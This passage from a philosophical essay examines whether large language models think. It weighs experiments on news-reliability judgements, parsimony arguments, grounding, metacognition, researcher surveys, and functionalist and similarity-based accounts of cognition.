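Quattrociocchi and colleagues also draw on an experiment from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. Six language models rated 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. For each site, the models received the text of the homepage but no definition of reliability. The researchers compared the models' ratings with those of NewsGuard, whose experts follow a fixed protocol and had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

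The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They were less accurate on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35% of these and GPT-4o mini rejected 32%. The models were also more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right. The researchers suspect that extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so that models mistake legitimate conservative journalism for the unreliable kind.

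Loru and colleagues compared models with ordinary people by giving the same procedure to 50 Italian-speaking volunteers and to a group of agents running on one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. (An agent is a language model that can use tools, in this case a program for downloading web pages.) Both groups chose and ranked five of six criteria for reliability, looked at a site's homepage and up to two of its articles, and then judged the site reliable or unreliable. Among the 27 Italian sites that both groups could assess, the agents identified every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones. The volunteers' verdicts bore no clear relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that the volunteers considered reliable.

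The models agreed fairly well with experts, while the agents often disagreed with ordinary people. In the published study, the six models and the 50 people took part in separate comparisons, but Quattrociocchi's article in Scientific American describes a single experiment with both, in which the models' justifications differed from people's even when their conclusions were similar.

Volunteers and agents both put factual accuracy first, but their other criteria differed. The agents consistently ranked transparency about ownership in their top three, whereas the volunteers rarely chose it and often put it last. The volunteers cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. This fits poorly with the idea that people weigh evidence while models respond to surface features. Loru and colleagues themselves say that the agents' priorities resemble the way professional fact-checkers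 work, and that people often rely on surface cues and intuition.

Some models did almost as well with only a site's web address as with its homepage, which is more direct evidence of how they reached their verdicts. On the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, GPT-4o mini got 0.77 with the address and 0.79 with the page, and Gemini 1.5 Flash got 0.78 and 0.86. Presumably they relied heavily on what they had already learned about the outlets. But Quattrociocchi writes in Scientific American that people also judge a headline by what they expect from the source's record, among other things, and a journalist can judge a notorious tabloid from its address without opening the page.

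The strongest conclusions about mechanism go beyond the data. Both groups ranked accuracy first, and Loru and colleagues attribute this to likely deliberation in the volunteers and to word associations in the model. But the experiment recorded the same choice from both and measured neither process. They hedge, writing that models "may rely on lexical associations". In the magazine article, Quattrociocchi drops the hedge and says that models cannot carry out the steps by which people judge a headline.

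### People with their surroundings, models without

Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning that fluent text can pass for knowledge, but they think Quattrociocchi and colleagues base it on the wrong comparison. It compares a person who has a body, a past, colleagues and institutions with a bare model, without the search tools, instructions and human reviewers that usually surround it. Cabitza and Colombo argue that much of the contrast comes from this setup.

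They also think the comparison idealises human thinking. People often mistake correlations for causes, misread social situations and feel sure when they shouldn't. Science and medicine are more reliable than any one person because of written records, replication and hostile reviewers. The experiment with news sources supports this view. The models came close to the judgements of experts with a detailed protocol. The volunteers, who had only a homepage, a couple of articles and a short list of criteria, gave judgements that were far from the experts'.

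Matching the stages is also a problem. The seven-stage scheme pairs tokenisation with perceiving a whole scene, but Cabitza and Colombo doubt that the two play the same kind of role in their systems. They say that a lawyer has to move a pen to write an argument, yet moving the pen does not correspond to interpreting the argument. We could make people look equally mindless by matching a model's finished answer with the light-sensitive cells of the eye, which cannot recognise objects or intentions.

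This objection is much stronger against some fault lines than others. If people owe much of their caution and causal insight to their surroundings, a comparison of those traits should either remove the surroundings or give the model similar ones. But a person alone on an island, without books or colleagues, would still have senses, memories and desires, so the objection is weaker against differences in these. Cabitza and Colombo grant that a model lacks a lived world, purposes of its own and responsibility for what it writes, and they don't regard any present system as a knower comparable to a person. Their main interest is whether the whole arrangement of people and machines produces trustworthy results. A doctor who must check a model's advice against the relevant guideline is safer than one who asks only the model, but we can't infer from this whether the model thinks.

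### The argument from parsimony

A sceptic can also ask what we need to assume to explain a model's output, without comparing the model to humans. Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, says we need to assume very little. We know how engineers built language models, and he thinks the statistical relations they learned between tokens are enough to produce everything they write. He therefore says that anyone who claims the models also have cognitive processes must provide "extraordinary evidence".

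He compares this with an older dispute in psychology. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that a person says "Mozart" on hearing a certain symphony because earlier rewards have made that response more likely. Other psychologists argued that rewards were not enough and that the explanation also had to include mental processes. They could observe the behaviour but did not know the mechanism, so it was reasonable to ask what else was necessary. Roitblat says that we know the mechanism of language models and have to ask whether we are justified in adding anything to it.

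As his main illustration, Roitblat asked ChatGPT which weighs more, a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead. The feathers do, because a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. ChatGPT replied that they weigh the same, even though it stated the conversion correctly in the same answer. Roitblat then searched the web for similar questions. He found 4,750 results for the familiar version, with a pound of each, in one word order and 1,240 in another. For his own version he found only one, posted after the model was trained. He concluded that the common wording had controlled the answer.

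That plausibly explains this mistake without mentioning reasoning, but it is far more specific than the statement that models learn statistical relations between tokens. The difference matters because, as Grzankowski and colleagues explain, a simpler explanation makes a cognitive one superfluous only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the simpler one is better.

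Everything a chess computer does is the execution of machine instructions, but we can still say that it chose a move by looking eight moves ahead. If we discover that it copied the move from a stored list of openings, we have to give up the claim that it looked ahead. Saying that a language model predicts the next token is like saying that the computer executes instructions, since a model can predict what follows "2 + 2 =" either by adding or by recalling the answer. But if we find that a model repeated the answer to a familiar riddle, we have to give up the claim that it worked the answer out, just as we did with the copied chess move.

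Grzankowski and colleagues add that parsimony decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. Matrix multiplication explains every output of a model after the fact, but it doesn't let anyone predict which questions the model will get wrong. The hypothesis that a model is matching familiar wording predicts that it will fail when a small change to a well-known question changes the answer, while the hypothesis that it has a general method predicts that it will mostly still answer correctly. Both hypotheses are consistent with everything Roitblat says about how engineers build and train models, so choosing between them requires tests.

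People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it should have been Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that a model may get an altered riddle wrong for a similar reason, because it associates the riddle too quickly with a learned reply. We don't infer from the mistake about Moses that people cannot reason, so one wrong answer about feathers is weak evidence that a model cannot reason.

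Roitblat is right that a claim with low initial odds needs strong evidence, but enough ordinary tests can provide it. Suppose we think the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a model having a general method for addition, and that a model with such a method is ten times as likely to succeed with numbers of a new length. After success with three new lengths the odds are even, and after five they are 100 to 1 in favour, provided that each result is independent evidence. Roitblat observes that a machine using the usual method of carrying digits could add numbers of any length, but he says it could do so without understanding addition. If he means that no performance could ever count as evidence of understanding, then he is no longer relying on parsimony and needs to explain what understanding requires.

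### Refutation by a missing condition

A denial does not need parsimony, or an overall score, if its defender can show that models lack something indispensable. The argument then has this form:

1. Nothing can have capacity C without feature F.
2. Language models lack F.
3. So language models do not have C.

A dolphin is shaped like a tuna and lives in the sea, but it has lungs instead of gills, so we can tell it isn't a fish without measuring how similar dolphins and tuna are overall. An argument of this form about language models would refute one part of the argument from the missing measure, the claim that only a measure can show that human and model cognition are not sufficiently alike. It doesn't have to assume that cognition must resemble ours, because the missing feature might be something that any thinking creature needs.

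Sometimes such an argument plainly succeeds. To remember last week's conversation, a system must have kept some trace of it, so a chatbot that stores nothing between conversations cannot remember it, even if it talks convincingly as though it does. The argument works here because a stored trace is clearly necessary and the chatbot has none, but remembering past conversations is a narrow capacity.

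Broader denials also have to show that models lack some feature and that thinking requires it. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an argument by the linguist Emily Bender and others, who hold that a model's text cannot rest on any model of the reader's mind because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that anyone has shown this feature to be missing. A network that learns to predict what people write, and then to give answers that people prefer, might well come to represent what people think and want. They also doubt that cognitive science is advanced enough to say with confidence which capacities require which features. Anyone who claims to have proved that models don't think has to answer both doubts, though neither shows that models have the feature.

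For most of the seven fault lines, Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer little argument that cognition depends on the difference. They mention fear of death, for instance, among the motives that shape human judgement. It may well be one, but a person who lost that fear would still think. The list counts more against the claim that models judge as humans do, because its defenders have to explain why such large differences don't matter.

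### Grounding and metacognition

Grounding is the fault line where it is easiest to show that models lack something. A model trained only on text has never seen or touched anything. Many current models also take images and sound, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this access is still derivative because the model does not explore the world with a body. Requiring bodily exploration makes the condition stricter. A person born almost completely paralysed can do very little of it, yet nobody doubts that such a person thinks. If the condition is only some sensory contact with the world, models with cameras and microphones begin to meet it.

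Showing that grounding is necessary is harder. In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi asks us to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. We would be right not to let her examine us, because she doesn't know how a tense abdomen feels under the hand. But she could know that the pain of appendicitis often begins near the navel and moves to the lower right. The example shows that some medical knowledge requires contact with bodies, but not that all of it does.

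Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that knowledge in general does not require direct contact with the things it is about. They are answering a thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns, from the signals alone, to predict what the two people on the islands will say to each other. Bender and Koller maintain that the octopus can never grasp what the words mean, because it has never encountered the things they refer to. Gomes and Shyam reply that we can use what we already know as evidence for further knowledge, just as we use what we see. Human texts contain much knowledge that people gained by observation and experiment, and they think a system can acquire it from the texts.

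Geologists know from earthquake records and existing theory that the Earth has a solid inner core, although nobody has been there. A defender of grounding will answer that geologists have at least handled solid objects, so they know what "solid" means, whereas the octopus has no such starting point. The disagreement is then about whether knowledge must trace back to the knower's own experience or can rest on other people's. The defender might be right about that, but needs more support than the fact that models start from text, which Gomes and Shyam accept.

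The metacognition fault has the opposite weakness. Judging well quite plausibly requires some sense of how likely one is to be wrong, and a system that could never doubt anything would plausibly not be judging at all. But this would be a condition on judgement, and not obviously on every kind of cognition. Some stroke patients are unaware that one of their arms is paralysed and insist that they can move it, but they can still follow a conversation and do sums. They have lost the ability to monitor one particular thing, and it is harder to say what would remain of thought without any monitoring.

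Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that models lack metacognition because a model must always produce an output and so cannot suspend judgement. A model must produce tokens, but the tokens can be "I don't know". They reply that such words don't signal any internal confidence. That could be true, but it doesn't follow from the words being produced by token prediction, since the model produces all its words that way, including the correct ones. Loru and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question, because it required a verdict of reliable or unreliable, with no option to express doubt.

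We could test the claim by asking a model many questions and having it state its confidence in each answer. If it is right about 90% of the time when it says 90%, and about 60% of the time when it says 60%, we can use its stated confidence to judge how reliable its answers are. We can't if its accuracy is the same whatever confidence it states. Smolin and Wilder's finding that strong models decide in line with their stated probabilities doesn't settle this, because those probabilities could be far too high or too low. Even if the model were well calibrated, a sceptic could say that it has learned which kinds of question people tend to find hard. To test that, we would have to find out what the stated confidence depends on inside the model.

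## The case for suspending judgement

Someone who finds neither side convincing can suspend judgement. This is itself a position, because it implies that people who take a side are claiming more than their evidence supports.

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick comes close to this position. In *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025), a Quanta Magazine podcast episode, she says "I haven't picked a side" and explains that we don't really know what we mean by words such as understanding, thinking and knowing. In *What Is Claude?*, an article for The New Yorker, the journalist Lewis-Kraus describes how Pavlick sorts people by their reactions to language models into "fanboys", who believe the models are intelligent, and "curmudgeons", who insist that there is nothing there. Pavlick adds that it is also fine "to not know".

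Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, writes in *Does AI Understand the World?* that he has avoided the question because there is no widely agreed scientific test for understanding. But in the same letter he says that models do understand the world to some extent, mainly because a network trained only on moves from the board game Othello turned out to keep track of the board.

Pavlick and Ng base their caution on unclear words and the lack of an agreed test, not on the missing similarity measure. Someone who suspends judgement because that measure is missing can still use these points, and can add that we know too little about the human side of the comparison.

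### The human side of the comparison

Granger (2020), in *Toward the quantification of cognition*, writes that decades of research have produced "few if any specifications" of human mental abilities. Engineers can specify the thrust of a rocket engine or the strength of a type of steel, and then check whether a particular engine or beam meets the specification. Nobody can do this for understanding a sentence. Suppose someone asks Siri, Apple's assistant, for the nearest gas station and it replies "Dialing Stillnorth bookstore". We have no description of correct understanding to check the reply against, so, as Granger observes, we call it an error only because it makes no sense to us.

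Without a specification, researchers can also misjudge what they have achieved. Programs for reading handwriting once did so well on the available tests that people in the field thought they were succeeding. Then websites began using captchas, which are distorted letters meant to keep out automated visitors. People read the simple ones easily, but the programs failed, and by Granger's account it took roughly ten more years to develop programs that could read them reliably. Someone who favours suspending judgement can argue that today's tests of reasoning may be no better than the handwriting tests were before captchas.

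The missing specification also counts against denials, including one of Granger's. He says that a human playing the board game Go is not doing the same task as the program AlphaGo, because AlphaGo has played millions of games, the number that hundreds of thousands of people might play in their lifetimes. The two learned very differently, but a slow learner and a fast one can end up playing the same way, and without a description of what goes on in a human player we can't say that the program does something else. Granger is more careful a few lines later, where he writes only that the two specifications "may be" wildly different.

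Granger also tries to fill the gap. He draws on human abilities, brain anatomy and the mathematics of grammar to conclude that human cognition belongs to a class of abstract machines called nested-stack automata. A stack is a memory in which items are added and removed at the top, like a pile of plates, and a nested-stack machine can also start new stacks inside an existing one. Such machines are less powerful than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. Even if he is right, we couldn't tell from this how similar a model's thinking is to ours, because two machines in the same class can solve a problem by very different steps.

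### What the experts think

In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers who work on language processing, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, cite this as a sign of stark division. They call the available methods from cognitive science "inadequate" for resolving it, though they lean towards denying that the models of the time understood language as people do.

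The even split is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey's organisers estimated that they had reached about five percent of the field, according to the news site The Decoder. Their question was also about what is possible in principle, so someone could agree and still think that no existing model understood anything.

For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be. About 56% of students considered the current systems intelligent, compared with 48% of postdocs and 23% of senior researchers.

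Since 71% of the researchers called the systems unintelligent, the survey doesn't show that experts can't decide. The 62% who said that we have no adequate test of intelligence give more support to suspending judgement. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% (71 + 62 − 100) called the systems unintelligent while believing that no such test exists. They may have relied on known differences between people and models instead, or they may have wanted to say that they didn't know. The survey offered only four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no "don't know" option, so we can't tell how many researchers would suspend judgement.

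The respondents agreed much more about what intelligence involves. Most considered three abilities relevant: generalisation (86%), adaptability (83%) and reasoning (83%). For each ability, between 54% and 59% thought that current systems lacked it. So the disagreement was at least partly about what the systems could do, which tests can help to settle. However, Højer and colleagues warn that two respondents may have meant different things by "reasoning". The answers are also nearly two years old and concern models that developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence of how researchers disagree than of what models now lack.

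### Where to put the bar

People who agree about what a system does can still disagree about whether that is enough to call it intelligent. According to *Pseudointelligence* (2023), calling a model intelligent really means calling it "intelligent-enough", which has meaning only relative to a particular class of evaluators. The paper defines a capability as a probability distribution over questions and acceptable answers. An evaluator questions the model, possibly choosing each question in light of earlier replies, and judges whether it appears to have the capability. A model might satisfy every evaluator who can ask ten questions but fail to satisfy one who can ask ten thousand. Both verdicts would be correct for their evaluators, and the definition doesn't tell us which one decides whether the model is intelligent.

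Sceptics can use this freedom to set the standard very high. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, who concluded from reasoning models' failures on larger versions of logic puzzles that the models do not think. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs need at least 1,023. Many people would make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, and *NLP Meets the World* (2025) notes that some arguments against cognition in models would, taken literally, exclude humans too. Enthusiasts can set the standard too low, for example by requiring only that a model pass an exam whose questions and answers were in its training text.

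The word "thinking" gives us little help in deciding how much like us a model must be. According to The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* (2026), we applied such words to ourselves and "by loose extension to things that seemed sufficiently like us". Nobody had to say how much likeness was sufficient while only people could hold a conversation. Millière and Buckner write that researchers start from different assumptions about meaning and representation, often without stating them, and that these assumptions determine which evidence they accept. Each side can therefore think its own standard is obvious.

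But if gaps like these were always a reason to suspend judgement, we would have to suspend it in cases where hardly anyone is in doubt.

### Other people's minds

We also have no agreed measure of how alike two people's cognition is. One person works out 7 × 29 as 7 × 30 minus 7, and another as 140 plus 63. Both get 203, and we don't ask how they did it or scan their brains before saying that both can multiply. If premise 2 of the argument from the missing measure were true, and only a measure could show that two minds are sufficiently alike, we would have to suspend judgement about other people too.

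A defender of suspending judgement can reply that we know a great deal about our neighbours before they speak. They belong to our species, their brains developed in the same way as ours, and they learned to speak among other people. Because of this shared background, we can infer a lot from a little behaviour. We have no such background with language models, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as disrupting the practical association between linguistic and cognitive capacities.

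*Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in current AI. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) reports a test in which the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 problems from a website for coding competitions. GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, and it solved all ten problems from before that year but none of the ten from after it. A person who solved the first ten would almost certainly have solved some of the others. GPT-4's successors do much better on new problems, but the case shows how the same score can mean different things for a person and a model.

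Ananya's Science News article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes another difference between humans and models. Researchers asked GPT-4 and other models questions about AI-generated text and images, and the models frequently answered incorrectly. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, calls this a paradox because humans have to understand something before they can write correctly about it.

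The reply is a good reason to ask for more evidence about models than about people, but it doesn't show that we could never have enough. A mechanic who knows a make of car can judge after a short drive that its brakes will probably hold in the rain. With a prototype, she has to test the brakes in the rain because she can't rely on what she knows about similar cars, but she doesn't need to measure how similar the prototype is to other cars.

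The reply also creates a problem for the defender. If shared origin and build can justify the belief that two people are sufficiently alike, then that belief can be justified without a measure of similarity, and premise 2 is false as a general rule. The defender then has to explain why only a measure could justify the belief that a language model and a person are sufficiently alike.

### Thermometers that disagreed

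People also knew a good deal about heat before they agreed on how to measure it, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometers contained different liquids. Suppose an instrument maker marks each one 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, then divides the distance between the marks into equal steps. The thermometers agree at both ends but disagree in the middle, because each liquid expands in a different pattern as it warms. When a mercury thermometer shows 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol shows about 44 and one filled with water about 26. It seemed that nobody could find out which was right without already knowing the true temperature.

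We don't need a similarity score to say that two people think more like each other than either thinks like a pocket calculator, just as nobody had to settle how to measure temperature to know that boiling water is hotter than melting ice.

The history also bears on premise 3, because a measure could be correct before anyone agreed on it. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault chose between types of thermometer by comparing thermometers of the same type with one another, since a type can't be reliable if its thermometers give different readings at the same temperature. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed closely. He therefore had a reason to prefer air thermometers without knowing the true temperature and before there was general agreement. Researchers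 could similarly have good reasons to prefer one similarity measure while others still used its rivals.

A defender of suspension can answer that heat was an easier case. Anyone could feel the difference between ice and boiling water, and the thermometers at least gave the same order from colder to hotter. Similarity measures sometimes give conflicting answers even about which of two pairs of networks is more alike. Intuition may also be a poor guide to language models, as touch is to lukewarm water, which feels warm to a hand that has just been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water. A model might likewise seem thoughtful to someone used to calculators and mindless to someone who compares it with a colleague.

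That may be right about language models, but it is a claim about how hard this particular case is, and it needs evidence. The lack of a measure isn't enough to establish it, because people could easily tell that boiling water was hotter than ice before they could measure temperature.

### Changing confidence without a score

Evidence can make us more or less confident that language models think, even if it doesn't settle the question. We can calculate how much our confidence should change without a similarity score. The Science News article describes an experiment by Erik Arakelyan and colleagues that suits this approach. They gave six language models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second. For example, "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" implies "Sweat built up upon his face". When a model judged a pair correctly, the researchers reworded the second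 sentence without changing its meaning and asked again.

Suppose we are 30% confident that a certain model judges such pairs by their meaning and not by superficial features of the wording. Suppose also that a model that goes by meaning would keep its verdict after a rewording 90% of the time, and one that goes by wording 45% of the time. A kept verdict is then twice as likely if the claim is true. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the new level of confidence:

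P(meaning | verdict kept) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.45) = 0.27 / 0.585 ≈ 0.46

If the model keeps its verdict on one pair, our confidence in the claim rises from 30% to 46%, which is still too close to even to assert or deny it. A defender of suspending judgement can accept that, but if the model keeps its verdict on five pairs, and each result is independent evidence, our confidence rises to about 93%. If it changes its verdict on the first pair, our confidence falls to about 7%. In the actual experiment, the models changed as many as 58% of their decisions on sentences from outside their training data. By these invented numbers, that would be strong evidence against the claim for those models. Newer models may well do better, and we can use the same test to check.

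The calculation works because the claim is precise enough for us to know roughly what to expect if it is true and if it is false. "The model thinks" is too vague for that, so people can disagree about what it predicts. Suppose three people are each 30% confident that a model thinks, and then see it keep its verdict after a rewording. One may say that a kept verdict is twice as likely if the model thinks, and end up at 46%. Another, who believes that thinking requires a body, may see no reason why a model without one should do worse at rewordings, and stay at 30%. The third may expect a mindless program to be more consistent than a thinker, consider a kept verdict half as likely if the model thinks, and fall to 18%. Arakelyan makes a related complaint that mapping a model's ability to a human understanding of some capability is "already a vague statement".

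This reply supports suspending judgement about some claims because they are vague, not because we lack a measure of similarity. A similarity score would be one more piece of evidence, and the same people would disagree about how likely a score of, say, 0.7 is if the model thinks. They would have to clarify the claim before the score could help.

### How much is enough

Saying that language models are not sufficiently like us implies knowing how much likeness would be enough. People who defend suspending judgement cannot consistently say this, because they hold that nobody knows how much is enough.

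A defender of suspending judgement can avoid the problem by saying that we don't know whether the likeness is large enough, rather than that it is too small, which would be a denial. A traveller who has forgotten the airline's weight limit may not know whether his suitcase is too heavy, but he knows that a toothbrush is within the limit and a piano is over it, because he knows roughly what airlines allow. So an unknown threshold prevents a verdict only about things near where the threshold might be. To justify suspension, the defender has to show that language models fall in that range, or that the range is so wide that it includes almost everything.

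Her more careful statement also contains a threshold. It implies that we have less evidence than we need to assert or deny something, and there is no agreed number for how much we need either. If every use of "enough" required a measure, she couldn't say that the evidence is not enough.

The defender could answer that we make such judgements without a number all the time. A jury can see that one blurred photograph doesn't prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, although no law gives a percentage for reasonable doubt. That is true, but people who judge two minds to be alike, or unlike, without a number can give the same answer. Premise 2 would therefore rule out the defender's own conclusion as well as the two she objects to.

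### Which verdicts have to wait

Without premise 2, the case for suspending judgement has to be that the claims are unclear and the evidence doesn't yet distinguish between the alternatives. This is still a serious objection to sweeping statements such as "models think as we do" and "models don't think as we do at all", because neither specifies the respect in which the two are alike or different. An unqualified "models think" or "models don't think" is nearly as unclear until the speaker explains what would count as thinking. A denial can avoid this problem by showing that models lack something thinking requires.

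Many narrower claims can be judged without a measure of how alike human and model cognition are. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads an argument and chooses the statement that fits it. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not be barred from full citizenship for life. The model has to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early language model, did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they changed the test so that these words didn't help, BERT scored about as badly as it would have by guessing. They could conclude, without comparing BERT with a brain, that it had not solved the original test by following the arguments.

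A claim that a model has some ability can be just as well supported. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment on models trained only on text where verbs came right next to their subjects. The models still chose the right verb form in new sentences where many words separated the two. A model that had learned only to match neighbouring words would have failed, so these models had learned something more general about agreement between subjects and verbs. The result doesn't show that they represented grammar as people do.

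Other questions lie between these small ones and the question of whether models think. *Representation in large language models* (2025) asks whether models succeed at apparently cognitive tasks by using representations, which many researchers regard as the foundation of human and animal cognition. If they do, they are more likely to be "candidate cognizers themselves", according to the paper. The answer could make someone more or less confident that models think, even if they weren't ready to give a verdict.

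One can also reject an argument that language models do not think without concluding that they do. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued from considerations about rationality that language models do not think. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) replies that their argument fails, and that it leaves open the possibility that models think purely by association, without being rational. The paper claims only that models probably think in this way "if LLMs think at all", so someone who suspends judgement about whether models think can accept all of it.

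*Six misconceptions about large language models* recommends replacing the question of whether a model has a mind with questions about which tasks it can reliably perform and what kinds of agency people implicitly attribute to it. A list of tasks doesn't tell us whether anything is thinking, but Pavlick would answer that "thinking" is shorthand for a collection of things, and she expects the word to break up into smaller concepts that scientists can make precise. If she is right, people will stop suspending judgement as they answer the smaller questions, and they will have nothing left to settle with a similarity score. But if thinking is something more than these abilities, anyone who wants to wait for a measure has to say first what it should measure.

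## Whether cognition must resemble human cognition

According to Premise 1 of the argument from the missing measure, a measure should capture how closely a system's inner processes resemble human ones. If cognition doesn't require that resemblance, nobody needs to measure it before deciding whether a language model thinks.

### The same state in different materials

In the 1950s some philosophers held that a sensation is a brain process, much as water is H₂O. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that this kind of identity holds in both directions, since all water is H₂O and all H₂O is water. So if pain were the activity of certain human nerve cells, a creature without those cells could never be in pain. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in the 1960s that animals with nervous systems very different from ours, such as octopuses, can presumably be in pain too.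 One kind of mental state could then exist in many kinds of physical system, which philosophers call multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* includes properly programmed computers and imaginary aliens made of green slime among the possible cases.

Putnam instead proposed functionalism, which defines a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what it leads the creature to do. Similarly, a device is an alarm clock because people can set a time and it makes a noise at that time, whether it contains a spring, a quartz crystal or a phone's processor.

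Most theorists regard multiple realisability as a claim that evidence could refute. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, scientists could have discovered that memory depends on the same neural processes in every creature, but they didn't, so memory, unlike water, is probably multiply realisable. Early critics questioned whether the states that different creatures supposedly share have nothing physical in common. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more radical possibility, in which a single brain realises the same state in different ways at different times. A stroke patient who learns to speak again with the help of other brain areas may be an example.

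If Putnam is right, the fact that a language model runs on chips doesn't show that it can't think. But premise 1 is about representations and algorithms, and it is more contentious whether something can think if these differ from a human's.

### The same capacity by different methods

Functionalists can describe a mental state's role in more or less detail. Putnam's early version compared a mind to an abstract computing machine, defined by a table that gives its next step for every combination of input and state. If two systems must have the same table to share a belief, they must also work in much the same way, and a functionalist could accept premise 1. If a belief only has to respond to evidence and guide action, systems with very different algorithms can share it.

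*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes Putnam's idea as giving artificial intelligence "an important permission, but not an unlimited license", because some internal arrangements can't perform some functions reliably, or at all. A visual system has to keep track of which points in a scene are next to each other, and a hearing system has to separate frequencies as they change over time. These constraints on algorithms come from the tasks and would apply equally to a bat, a robot or a person.

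The constraints of hard tasks might still make capable systems resemble us. The contravariance principle holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so systems that succeed at very hard tasks will tend to use similar methods. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on the use of language models in linguistics, reports that the linguist Philip Resnik doubts that this principle holds for language. One of his reasons is that language is hard partly because it consists of very distinct subproblems. A system could perhaps solve each one in several ways. If the principle is right, a mechanism very unlike ours would be some evidence that a model lacks a difficult capacity, but the definition of that capacity would still not include resemblance to humans.

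*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes the opposite view. It defends a "structurally grounded" notion of cognition, which requires an artificial system's architecture and processes to correspond to those of its natural counterpart. On this view, language models aren't cognitive, because they don't help to explain how people retrieve and reason over what they know, or how they plan and decide.

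Resemblance to human cognition is a sensible requirement for a scientific model of the human mind, because a psychologist may learn very little about us from a program that reaches our answers by other means. But a system can have cognition without explaining ours, just as bats perceive moths by echolocation, which explains little about human sight.

Resnik imagines aliens who come to Earth, learn to produce language by reading all the text ever written, and have brains that we can probe. We might learn nothing from their brains about how children acquire language, but we would hardly doubt that the aliens think, partly because they managed to get here. We have no similar independent evidence about language models, so the example suggests only that a thinker needn't have learned language as we do, not that anything that learns from text thinks.

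Defenders of the structural view can also point out that some words for capacities specify a method. A girl who remembers that 1,035 divided by 23 is 45 hasn't done long division. Remembering likewise requires a stored trace. These words restrict which processes count, but they don't require those processes to resemble human ones. A machine that goes through the steps of long division is doing long division, and it would be even if no person had ever used the method.

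*Against Coercion* (2026) accepts that important parts of human thinking probably depend on our nervous system, including its emotional tone, what we notice and which goals we pursue. But it calls the claim that all thinking must have these features "pure speciesism". It also cites the discovery of an internal workspace in advanced models, which it describes as mirroring human cognition, as evidence that they think. These positions are compatible because resemblance to human cognition can be evidence of thinking without being required for it.

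### Alike in what respect

Premise 1 has another problem, which doesn't depend on functionalism. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar conveys almost no information until someone specifies how they are similar. He called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" (quoted in *Similarity*, a 2010 blog post on classification in biology).

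Counting all the properties that two things share can't replace choosing a respect in which to compare them, if a property is just a set of things, as Goodman assumed. For example, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of a person, a crow, a language model and a pocket calculator. The person and the crow are both in four of these sets: the pair alone, the pair with the model, the pair with the calculator, and all four. The person and the calculator are also both in four sets, as is every other pair. In a world of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so by this count everything is equally similar to everything else.

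Judging how alike two things are means choosing which properties matter, and the choice depends on what we want to know. We can reasonably treat being an animal as a genuine property and "being a crow or a calculator" as not one, but in doing so we are already choosing. In Goodman's example of bags at an airport, a spectator may compare their shape and colour, the pilot their weight, and a passenger their destination and owner. They will give different answers about which bags are most alike, and none of them is mistaken.

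The psychologist Amos Tversky built this choice into a formula. If A and B are the relevant features of two things a and b, their similarity is

s(a, b) = θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A \ B) − β · f(B \ A)

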